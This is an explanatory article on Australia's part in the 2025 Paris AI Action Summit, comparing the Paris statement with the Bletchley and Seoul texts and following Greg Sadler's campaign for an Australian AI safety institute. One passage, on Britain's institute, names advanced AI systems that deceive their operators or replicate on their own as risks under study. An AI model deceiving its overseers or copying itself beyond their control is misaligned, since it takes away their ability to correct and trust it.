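# Greg Sadler on Australia and the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

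## What Australia signed in Paris

Greg Sadler is the chief executive of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that recommends policies for reducing the country's largest risks. He also coordinates and speaks for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that organises open letters from Australian experts. He came to this work from the public service. According to the author's note to Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, he previously worked on disaster planning and on assessing the risks of foreign interference. The notice for his conference talk *Good Ancestors* (2023) also lists senior posts in catastrophic risk, counter-terrorism and cyber security.

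Sadler's argument about Australian diplomacy starts with the Seoul summit of May 2024. *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, his article in The Strategist of 8 April 2025, argues that Australia committed at Seoul to creating an AI safety institute and had not done so. Such an institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government. The article came out eight weeks after the AI Action Summit in Paris and does not mention it. But the strength of his complaint depends partly on that summit, because Australia signed a new text there that could have renewed the earlier promises or let them lapse.

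### The summits before Paris

The Paris meeting was the third in a series. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, which Australia signed along with 27 other countries and the European Union, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

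South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) lists three documents that Australia agreed to there: the Seoul Declaration, an annexed statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, and a ministerial statement. Only ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration. AI companies separately made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit.

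Seoul also set in motion what became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the group through which governments' safety institutes and equivalent offices cooperate. Several countries announced that they would work through such a network, and Australia said it would join, with the department coordinating. The ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Australia had no institute when it joined, so membership evidently did not require one. (It has one now: the minister Andrew Charlton has described it as "up and running".)

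France and India co-chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, whereas Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people. The name no longer included "safety", and the official programme focused mostly on innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries.

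### The text of the statement

Australia signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, a short document of six numbered paragraphs. A footnote in the Élysée's press version (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

In the opening paragraph, the signatories call the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift", tie their work to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and name three principles: science, solutions (with a focus on open AI models) and policy standards. In the second paragraph, they stress the diversity of the "AI ecosystem" and the need to help developing countries build their own capacity. They first mention safety here, where they say they hope to see AI that is human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy.

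Most of the substance is in the third paragraph. After acknowledging a long list of existing initiatives, from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to the G7's Hiroshima process, the signatories set six priorities:

- access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without concentration of the market
- good effects on work and labour markets
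- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- international cooperation on governance

The largest of the three actions is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, to support shared digital goods and help with data, computing power, audit, talent and finance. Australia was not among its nine founders, which were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The second action concerns energy, which the signatories say they discussed for the first time at a summit of this kind, and includes an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The third is a network of observatories, which Australia joined, to study how AI affects jobs.

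The fourth paragraph covers governance. The signatories want a "global reflection" on safety, which is listed first, and on sustainable development, innovation, international law, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirm their commitment to two United Nations projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel.

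Only the fifth paragraph is about safety, and it is three sentences long. In the first, the signatories affirm that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In the second, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In the third, they make the paragraph's only commitment to future action, which is to keep addressing risks to information integrity and continue work on transparency. The sixth paragraph lists upcoming events: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit.

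Word counts are a crude measure, but they are informative for a text this short. "Safe" and "safety" occur six times. Two of those uses are in lists of adjectives, one is in the list of topics for reflection, and one is in the name of the Bletchley summit. "Risks" occurs once, in reference to information integrity.

By contrast, the same Australian government had agreed in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, either from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (systems that do not do what people want). It had also agreed that these risks were most worrying in cybersecurity and biotechnology, that nobody fully understood the capabilities behind them, and that they could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The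 signatories placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of frontier AI, to be met through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies based on it, and they resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety.

The Paris statement does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control, safety testing or any responsibility specific to developers. Its closest reference to testing is the word "audit", which appears in the list of services that the public interest platform might support.

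The Bletchley Declaration and the Paris text still have much in common. Both cover human-centric and trustworthy AI, the Sustainable Development Goals, the digital divide and help for developing countries. The Paris drafters expanded this shared material but left out Bletchley's agreed description of the danger and the programme of work that followed from it. The omitted material had imposed little on anyone, since governments at Bletchley had mostly "resolved" to cooperate and "encouraged" companies to be transparent, often with the qualifier "as appropriate".

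The Paris statement does not legally bind Australia or the other signatories either. The Council of the European Union's notice *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classes it as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, and records that all the delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. eWeek called it a "non-binding pledge". The text has no deadlines, reporting duties or mechanism for checking what signatories do.

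### Who signed and who refused

Reports differ on the number of signatories. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries, and CSIS gives 61 "countries and regional blocs". Most of the confusion comes from differences between the published lists. The Élysée's press version numbers its states from 1 to 58 but includes Estonia twice, so it names 57 states, along with 15 organisations, among them UNESCO, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. The version released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the Élysée's French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), drop the second Estonia, add Cambodia and leave out most of the organisations. Both list 60 parties, made up of 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The total may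 have changed again, because the Élysée said more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a reprint from the Guardian.

Australia is on all three lists. So are China, India, Japan, Canada, New Zealand and all 27 members of the European Union. Among the founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, eight of ten signed. The two that did not were the United States and Britain, which had the best-known institutes and are also two of Australia's closest security partners. (Four other parties to the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the 60 as well: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Their absence got far less attention.)

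The American government gave no formal reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, so any account of its motives is partly a reconstruction. CSIS wrote that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit is consistent with this. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that AI must stay free of "ideological bias". Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, also records his attack on two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR privacy rules, and his warning against technology from authoritarian regimes, which listeners took to mean China.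 But the statement contains almost no regulation, so if the United States was objecting to regulation, its objection was more to the direction of European policy than to the statement's six paragraphs.

Britain briefly explained why it did not sign. The prime minister's spokesperson said the government would sign only what was in the national interest. In a fuller explanation the same day, carried by the BBC, the government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a British minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated those reasons almost word for word in a letter of 24 July. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

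Not everyone accepted this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. Downing Street denied that, saying the decision was "about our own national interest". The public record does not settle the matter. By their own accounts, however, the United States objected that the text contained too much, while Britain objected that it said too little about security. A Bletchley-style passage on frontier risks might have partly met the British complaint without addressing the American one.

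### Australia's part in the summit

Australia sent officials to the Paris summit, which several dozen heads of state attended. A photograph of the delegation published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources shows Helen Wilson, one of its deputy secretaries, with the ambassador to France, Lynette Wood, and three others, none of them a minister. Wilson and another delegate, Chelle Adamson, knew the safety debate in Australia, having both spoken three months earlier at the first Australian AI Safety Forum, a Sydney event on the risks of advanced AI. According to the Gradient Institute (2024), Sadler helped organise the forum.

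Besides signing, Australia sat on the steering committee and in the working groups that led the summit's outcomes, by the department's account. It co-chaired official side events with Malaysia on safe and responsible AI in the region. It joined a statement on gender-based online harassment, with its online safety regulator, eSafety, in the lead. It also took part in a strand of the summit called "Trust in AI", which covered three initiatives from Bletchley and Seoul: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review of the evidence first published in full about a week earlier. While in Paris, Australian officials attended the second meeting of the institutes' network.

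The department told Australians that the Paris statement "builds on the work of the Bletchley and Seoul Summit Declarations". In 2024, it had written that the Seoul documents "build on" Bletchley. That was fair, because the Seoul summit took up the Bletchley agenda and added a plan for institutes to carry it out.

The claim is much harder to sustain for Paris. The signatories did commend both earlier summits by name, and nothing in the text withdrew or replaced what governments had agreed at them. But they *reaffirmed* their commitment to the two United Nations projects and only *noted* the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging that those commitments exist. They did not add to the earlier safety work or set a next step or date for it. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement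 "fails to build on" the safety commitments of the previous summits.

The department's sentence fits the "Trust in AI" strand much better than it fits the statement. Work on the Bletchley and Seoul projects continued in Paris with Australians present, but the statement Australia signed mentions neither the network of institutes nor the scientific report.

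## What the change of emphasis meant for safety cooperation

Neither Sadler nor Good Ancestors appears to have published anything that mentions the Paris summit by name. The closest evidence is in Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, written for the 2025–2028 term of government. The *White Paper* recommends that Australia attend the next summit, in India, and bid to host the one after it, "refocusing the agenda on core safety challenges". "Refocusing" implies that the agenda had moved away from those challenges, and Paris was the latest summit when the paper came out, so the phrase reads as a criticism of Paris. That is an inference, and the phrase does not identify a specific objection to the summit.

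Sadler's other comments from those months were about the earlier summits. In Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, a press release from before the May 2025 vote, he said it "sets a dangerous precedent" for Australia to make formal commitments and not follow through, referring to the commitments from Seoul. The charity Good Ancestors complains in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on the national cyber security strategy, that Australia has taken few tangible steps on AI risks since Bletchley. The Paris statement contained almost no promises about safety, so it was of little use to a campaigner trying to hold a government to its commitments. That may explain his silence, but Sadler has not given it as a reason.

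Other Australians did discuss Paris directly. An academic article from the week of the summit was titled *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety*. *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, a petition to Australia's delegation to the India summit, quotes the MIT professor Max Tegmark as saying of Paris that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". In *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?*, the Australian think tank Per Capita asked whether the country could keep copying larger nations' policies or needed capabilities of its own, a question close to Sadler's concerns.

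### Sadler's account of the international situation

Sadler described the wider situation in his article for The Strategist. Apart from what he wrote about Australia's own institute, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Global norms are eroding, so this is a bad time to break commitments to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the European Union.
2. The United States is deregulating its technology sector, taking risky bets on AI in government, and racing to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical system that would rival human thinking.
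3. China has created an AI safety institute, signalled that it intends to work with the Western network of institutes, and commented on how the world should govern powerful AI.
4. The American trends make it less likely that the frontier companies will deal with the dangers at their source. He lists offensive cyber capability, the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over advanced systems.
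5. Australia therefore needs to act.

He asserts the erosion of norms without giving an example. The closest he comes is describing how, in March 2025, an American industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta urged President Trump to bring Australia's News Media Bargaining Code into a trade war. The same submission complained about Australia's proposed regulation of high-risk AI. This is evidence that regulating American companies could be costly for Australia, which is a somewhat different point. The United States and Britain's refusal to sign in Paris would have been a more natural example, but an awkward one, since Britain is first on his list of partners to whom Australia should keep its word.

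Sadler's claims about the United States have the best support. Vance's speech in Paris fits them, and so does a later statement by Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation at the India summit in February 2026 and said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Cox, 2026, *Madeleine Cox Reports on the Call from the AI Impact Summit*). The talk of a race needs more care, because the American and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). Rivals can race and talk at the same time, though, and Sadler never wrote that they could not.

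If anything, the Chinese institute suggests that cooperation was still possible, and it makes Australia's lack of an institute look worse. It is not evidence that companies will neglect safety. China has shown interest in the network but had not joined by July 2026, when the network still had its original ten members.

Sadler's claim about the companies is a judgement, and some evidence points the other way. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy writer who was scathing about the summit, noted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the leading companies had kept working on their voluntary safety commitments in the run-up to it, with new ones from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Company safety policies were therefore multiplying just as American policy turned against regulation. This does not refute Sadler, because publishing a policy is much easier than controlling a danger, and "less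 likely" is a forecast. But the Seoul commitments were voluntary from the start, so deregulation could not remove a legal duty to keep them. His inference assumes that companies were behaving well partly because they expected regulation, which is plausible, but he does not argue for it in the article.

The final step in the argument is the biggest jump, because if the dangers begin inside American companies that the American government will not restrain, it is not obvious what Australia can do about them. Sadler answers that an institute would give the country expertise and a place in international discussions. He also considers the matter urgent, since he thinks transformative AI is a realistic prospect within the 2025–2028 term of government, so whatever influence Australia has will not last. Good Ancestors later gathered evidence that the country was unprepared. In a survey of 64 experts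 that it summarised in *Horizon 2*, more than 93% rated existing Australian measures against loss of control as inadequate. The survey deserves some caution because it comes from an advocacy group. It also bears only on whether Australia has a problem, which is easier to establish than whether acting alone would help.

### Rival readings of the summit

Several analysts outside Australia were as gloomy as Sadler in their assessments of the Paris summit itself. One of the harshest came from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Its *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argued that the meeting should have continued Bletchley's work of building consensus on frontier AI, but that it "pivoted to boosterism" and revealed deep fractures in international governance. Torchio (2025) raised a similar worry in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, whose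 subtitle asks whether this was "Au Revoir" to global AI safety.

Transformer's *Leaked*, published before the summit with a 30 January draft of the statement, gives the reasoning behind this alarm. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected human-level AI by 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away. If they were even roughly right, governments that ignored the prospect at the February 2025 summit were wasting one of the few chances they would get. Wildeford complained more specifically that the organisers had relegated the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI to a side event, despite its finding that methods of managing the risks were immature but could improve.

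Others welcomed the change. An article on eTrade for all concedes that Paris could look like a diplomatic failure but calls the summit a success because it ended Bletchley's concentration on one kind of risk and moved the debate towards innovation and the public good. Müller and Spielkamp, who run AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, were more guarded. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they welcomed AI's own sustainability becoming a subject of international politics. In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, McDermid (2025), who directs a centre for AI safety at the University of York, thought safety had not disappeared. After five days of meetings, McDermid was impressed by how many forms safety takes, including privacy.

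The summit's defenders and critics mostly agree about what happened. Defenders can say that Paris dropped only a narrow version of safety and made room for harms that people already suffer. Critics can reply that privacy and energy use already had plenty of forums, while the summits were nearly the only place where heads of government discussed losing control of AI. How convincing that reply is depends largely on how soon one expects very powerful systems, and Sadler sides firmly with the critics on that question.

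Both camps also faced a trade-off between a tight focus on safety and broad participation. A second commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, points out that the earlier summits kept that focus but limited participation, while France wanted something closer to the annual United Nations climate conferences. A gathering of more than 100 countries was never likely to agree on Bletchley's agenda. The same dispute resumed after the India summit. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) argued against the view that India had dropped frontier risks, though Ravindran had co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI and was defending his own work.

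### Britain's institute under a new name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Anyone who thought safety was in retreat could take this as confirmation. Sadler did not. In The Strategist he wrote that the institute had changed its name "without significantly changing its priorities", which he described as AI capabilities that help malicious actors and the possible loss of control of advanced systems, including systems that deceive their operators or replicate on their own. Since he regards these as national security problems, he suggested that "security" might have been the better name from the start, and a suitable one for Australia. (Australia chose "safety" anyway.)

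Four months later, his own organisation, Good Ancestors, described the renaming slightly differently. It wrote in a footnote to *Horizon 2*, citing the British government's announcement, that the new name reflected a "strengthened focus" on AI safety for national security, which implies some change. Both descriptions can be true if the institute was already working mainly on these dangers and the government wanted to make that clearer.

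The institute's later work supports Sadler more than it supports the pessimists. In July 2025 it published an analysis of how AI will enable crime, which Good Ancestors presented as an example for Australia to follow. In October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps in the evaluation of frontier models during training and testing, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). Even with "security" in its title, the institute was still studying the most capable models.

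### The network after Paris

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a better test of the claim that cooperation collapsed, because it depended on governments continuing to take part, and they did. By 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, the network had results from a joint exercise on how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), lists nine of the network's ten members as contributors, all except the United States.

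Safety work appears to have continued after Paris. American officials were back by July, when the network met in Vancouver alongside a large machine learning conference. DISR lists every member as present except Kenya. Singapore and Britain published a third joint exercise, this time on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with some independence. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. Australian researchers contributed to both strands, and Australia and Canada co-led a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content.

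In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The significant change was the loss of the word "safety", which MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). In terms that would have suited the Paris statement, the UK government attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and said that public trust was vital to the adoption of AI, and through it to jobs and innovation.

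The network's purpose narrowed along with its name. In the founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the members called themselves technical organisations "that aim to advance AI safety". They now aim to build shared methods for measuring what advanced AI can do. Measurement was always a large part of their work, and managing a danger requires some way of detecting it. But governments can agree on how to test a model without agreeing that any result should stop its release. This may be why the United States, which rejects global governance, has remained a member, though that is a guess.

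Two documents from Britain's institute show what the members have done under the new name. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, records agreement that evaluators should state their objectives, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. It leaves open whether evaluations should use "risk models" (explicit theories of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm), which is a basic question for a group founded to advance safety.

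The network then met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how the guidance helps outside evaluators to choose benchmarks, compare results, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. It is useful to standardise these practices, but none of them concerns what to do when a test finds something dangerous. The members are still paying attention to the worst dangers, however. In an accompanying article, Canada's institute argued for openness about evaluations but wanted evaluators to withhold sensitive material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The next round of guidance will concentrate on agents.

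Some of the cooperation still called safety is now bilateral. Australia signed a memorandum with Canada at the India summit. The two countries will exchange staff and develop testing methods together, according to Ayres and Charlton in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*. Australia also signed a memorandum with Britain. Its terms include joint research, sharing information on emerging risks, and a promise to support the renamed network, according to GovTech Review's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*.

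## The safety institute Australia had promised

Under its agreements with Britain and Canada, Australia is expected to have an institute that does its share of the work. It had no such institute in April 2025, when Sadler made his case in The Strategist. His first recommendation was to found one, which he presented as a matter of foreign relations as much as safety.

### Sadler's four reasons

The first reason is that broken promises damage relations with partners, who would trust Australia less if it had promised them an institute and failed to build one. Sadler does not name a partner that had complained. The argument also depends on what Australia had promised, which is less clear than he suggests.

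He also argues that an institute would give Australia "a seat at the table". He quotes Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, who warned that the country might have "little say" over AI systems that will increasingly affect it. Australia was already a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but an institute could give it more influence there, because officials who have tested a model themselves have findings to share. Even so, *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, an article from the Australian research centre ADM+S, points out that the country has little regulatory clout in AI because, unlike in mining, it is not a major player.

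Sadler's third reason is that if a government cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, it must depend on someone who can, and that party may want something in return. He writes that countries have used this kind of dependency as a "bargaining chip" in other areas of security, though he gives no example. An institute would help Australia form its own judgements, but the country would still import the models and need the developers' cooperation to test them thoroughly. The institute would also depend on other institutes at first, although depending on friendly countries is safer than depending on rivals or companies. Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech from July 2026, that the agreements with Britain and Canada gave Australia's new institute access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence.

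The last reason is about trade and rests on a complaint about Australian media and AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American industry group, sent it to the US Trade Representative on 11 March 2025 for a review of "Unfair and Non-Reciprocal Foreign Trade Practices" (CCIA, 2025). The media code makes designated technology companies help fund Australian journalism, according to Information Age's *Big tech wants Trump's help to weaken Australian laws*. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had consulted on "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI systems. These were legal duties that an Australian AI Act might impose. Sadler thought an Act had merit but "might face a rocky political path", whereas an institute would carry none of these political risks.

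This is probably the soundest of the four. A body that tests models and advises ministers costs American companies almost nothing, so a trade negotiator has little to object to. Such a body cannot order anyone to fix the dangers it finds, but Sadler's campaign asked for legislation as well as the institute.

### What the Seoul texts require

In its press release of 24 March 2025, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, the campaign wrote that Australia and the other participants at Seoul had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes". The quoted words appear in the Seoul Declaration without "committed to", as the full text in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows. In the fourth paragraph, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants "to create or expand AI safety institutes,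 research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", including supervisory bodies. The leaders endorsed work already under way without undertaking to start any, and an institute was only one of several options.

The annexed Statement of Intent is no stronger. The leaders "commend the collective work" of creating or expanding government-backed institutions and declare a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The ministers who met the next day wrote that they would share good practice through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", which again left open what form the institutions would take. UKTIN's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network*, an announcement on a British telecoms site, uses the word "committed", but in reference to launching the network.

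Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) later went further, stating that Husic promised at the Seoul summit that Australia would create an institute. None of the three summit documents contains that promise. He may have made it aloud, but the release does not quote him.

The Seoul texts, read literally, did not oblige Australia to create an institute, so Sadler's word "obligations" in the March release was too strong. His complaint works better as a point about expectations. Australia had applauded other countries for building institutes and then joined a network named after them, so it could expect its partners to ask where its own was.

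### Was Australia the only one?

Sadler also claimed that Australia was the only signatory yet to deliver. The declaration had ten other signatories, and the evidence on most of them supports his claim. Britain and the United States had announced institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit. Japan and Singapore had established theirs by the time of the Seoul summit, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. South Korea and Canada had announced theirs by then, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, and the campaign counted both as operating by April 2025. France launched a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. The European Union planned to use its AI Office, created under its AI Act, as its institute.

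That leaves Germany and Italy, which both signed at Seoul. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes them as potential members of the network at its launch, but neither was among the ten founders. Neither appears to have had a national safety institute when Sadler was writing. The AI Office serves the whole European Union, so they could cite it as theirs, and his claim holds if it counts.

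But the AI Office counts only if "other relevant institutions" count, and in that case Australia could also cite institutions such as CSIRO, its national science agency, which does AI research. The AI Office is a stronger example, because it had a unit dedicated to safety and Australia had no comparable body. A more careful version of the claim, that Australia alone had neither a safety institute nor membership of a bloc with an equivalent, would still have embarrassed the government.

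### Two letters and a scorecard

The campaign began with an open letter on 24 March 2025, shortly before a federal election. Its signatories asked the next government for a safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. They compared AI with aviation and argued that Australians were slow to adopt AI because the country lacked the frameworks that would give them confidence in its safety. Senator David Pocock, an independent, had already recommended an institute during a 2024 Senate inquiry, and neither major party had taken a position.

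The organisers timed the campaign for the election. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Good Ancestors cited forecasts of roughly a 40% chance of a hung parliament, in which independents and small parties might hold the balance of power. Supporters could use the campaign's website to ask local candidates where they stood.

The answers went into a scorecard, published on 30 April. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and Trumpet of Patriots fully backed both policies, as did Pocock and other independents. The Libertarians were generally opposed to what they called "government schemes". The opposition Coalition accused Labor, the governing party, of failing to take "decisive action" but gave no clear position on either policy. Both Labor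 and the Coalition got question marks, so no party with a realistic chance of forming a government had promised either policy. Labor then won a clear majority, which denied the crossbench the leverage the campaign had hoped for.

On 14 May, Tim Ayres's first day as industry minister, the campaign sent him an open letter from hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens, copied to his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. The demands were the same, but the letter put more weight on productivity. The campaign cited a KPMG study in which only a third of Australians trusted AI and 78% wanted stronger regulation, and argued that people would not use what they did not trust. This was a shrewd argument to make to a government that wanted faster adoption. Sadler said the decisions of the next 12 months would be "pivotal".

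### The institute

The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) said it would assess new AI capabilities, share information, publish research and advise where laws might need updating. They also said it would be able to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, though Charlton later explained that it works with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

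In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler welcomed the decision as "one of the key measures experts have been calling for". Two University of Queensland researchers quoted alongside him were warier. Michael Noetel wanted the institute's leader to be focused on frontier AI and have "credibility in Silicon Valley". Alexander Saeri wanted the institute to have enough money for staff and computing, and a mission centred on risks of severe or catastrophic harm.

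They got only part of this. The institute's first head, Kate Conroy, is a philosopher and air force reservist who has worked on the ethics of military AI and on Queensland's rules for AI in government, according to Australia's ABC News (2026). The remit is also wider than Saeri wanted. It covers both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build them, and "downstream" harms to the people affected by their use. The scorecard had called for a "well-funded, independent" institute, but this one is inside the industry department.

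Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The British institute spends £66 million a year by the campaign's figures, more than fifteen times as much. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) lists budgets of about A$11 million a year for Singapore's institute and A$50 million over five years for Canada's, so Australia's annual budget is the smallest of the four. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the challenge would be to provide "meaningful support and advice" with that funding.

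Even so, by Charlton's account, the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, and its staff included people who had worked at Britain's institute and at Google DeepMind. It has a project with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, on what happens when many AI agents interact. Even if each agent behaves acceptably on its own, errors or malicious instructions can spread between them, and no single organisation can see the whole system. A second project, led by CSIRO with British support, is about how people can oversee and verify the work of highly capable AI systems.

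Sadler said the institute "wouldn't have happened" without the people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted members of parliament. Nobody outside the government can check that. The campaign had put the proposal to the responsible minister six months earlier, but the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had also called for an institute, according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. The ministers mentioned neither the letters nor Seoul in their announcement. They justified the institute as a way to build public confidence in AI, which was close to the campaign's pitch in May, but Sadler was not the only one making that argument. The campaign probably helped, along with pressure from other groups.

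At least one signatory of the March 2025 letter, the human factors professor Paul Salmon, was due to join the institute in July 2026 as its research lead for safety science. His appointment shows that the government was willing to hire a supporter of the campaign, but it does not show that the campaign's supporters persuaded the government.

### Mandatory guardrails, dropped and partly revived

The campaign's other demand failed a week after the institute's announcement, when the government released a National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 that relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute judged that the plan "essentially shelves" the mandatory guardrails, and Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported that Labor had rejected the separate AI legislation that Husic wanted. When a journalist asked about the change, Ayres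 pointed to new guidance from the National AI Centre, which he called "not mandatory guardrails, but guardrails for business adoption".

Some experts offered respectable arguments for this choice. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), the legal scholar Niloufer Selvadurai welcomed an approach that adds to existing law only where there is a gap. Javaan Chahl, an engineer, doubted that anyone could define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. Sadler had already answered the first argument earlier in 2025, when Good Ancestors published its survey of experts. He accepted that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI in medical devices and aviation, but said in Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* that "no regulator is addressing the risks of general-purpose AI". An institute without powers could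 not fill that gap, though it could study it.

The government returned to legislation in July 2026, which Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called a significant change of course. That month, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian Standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*. The standards mostly covered the rights of Australian artists and the power and water that data centres use, and rules for frontier models came only after an accident.

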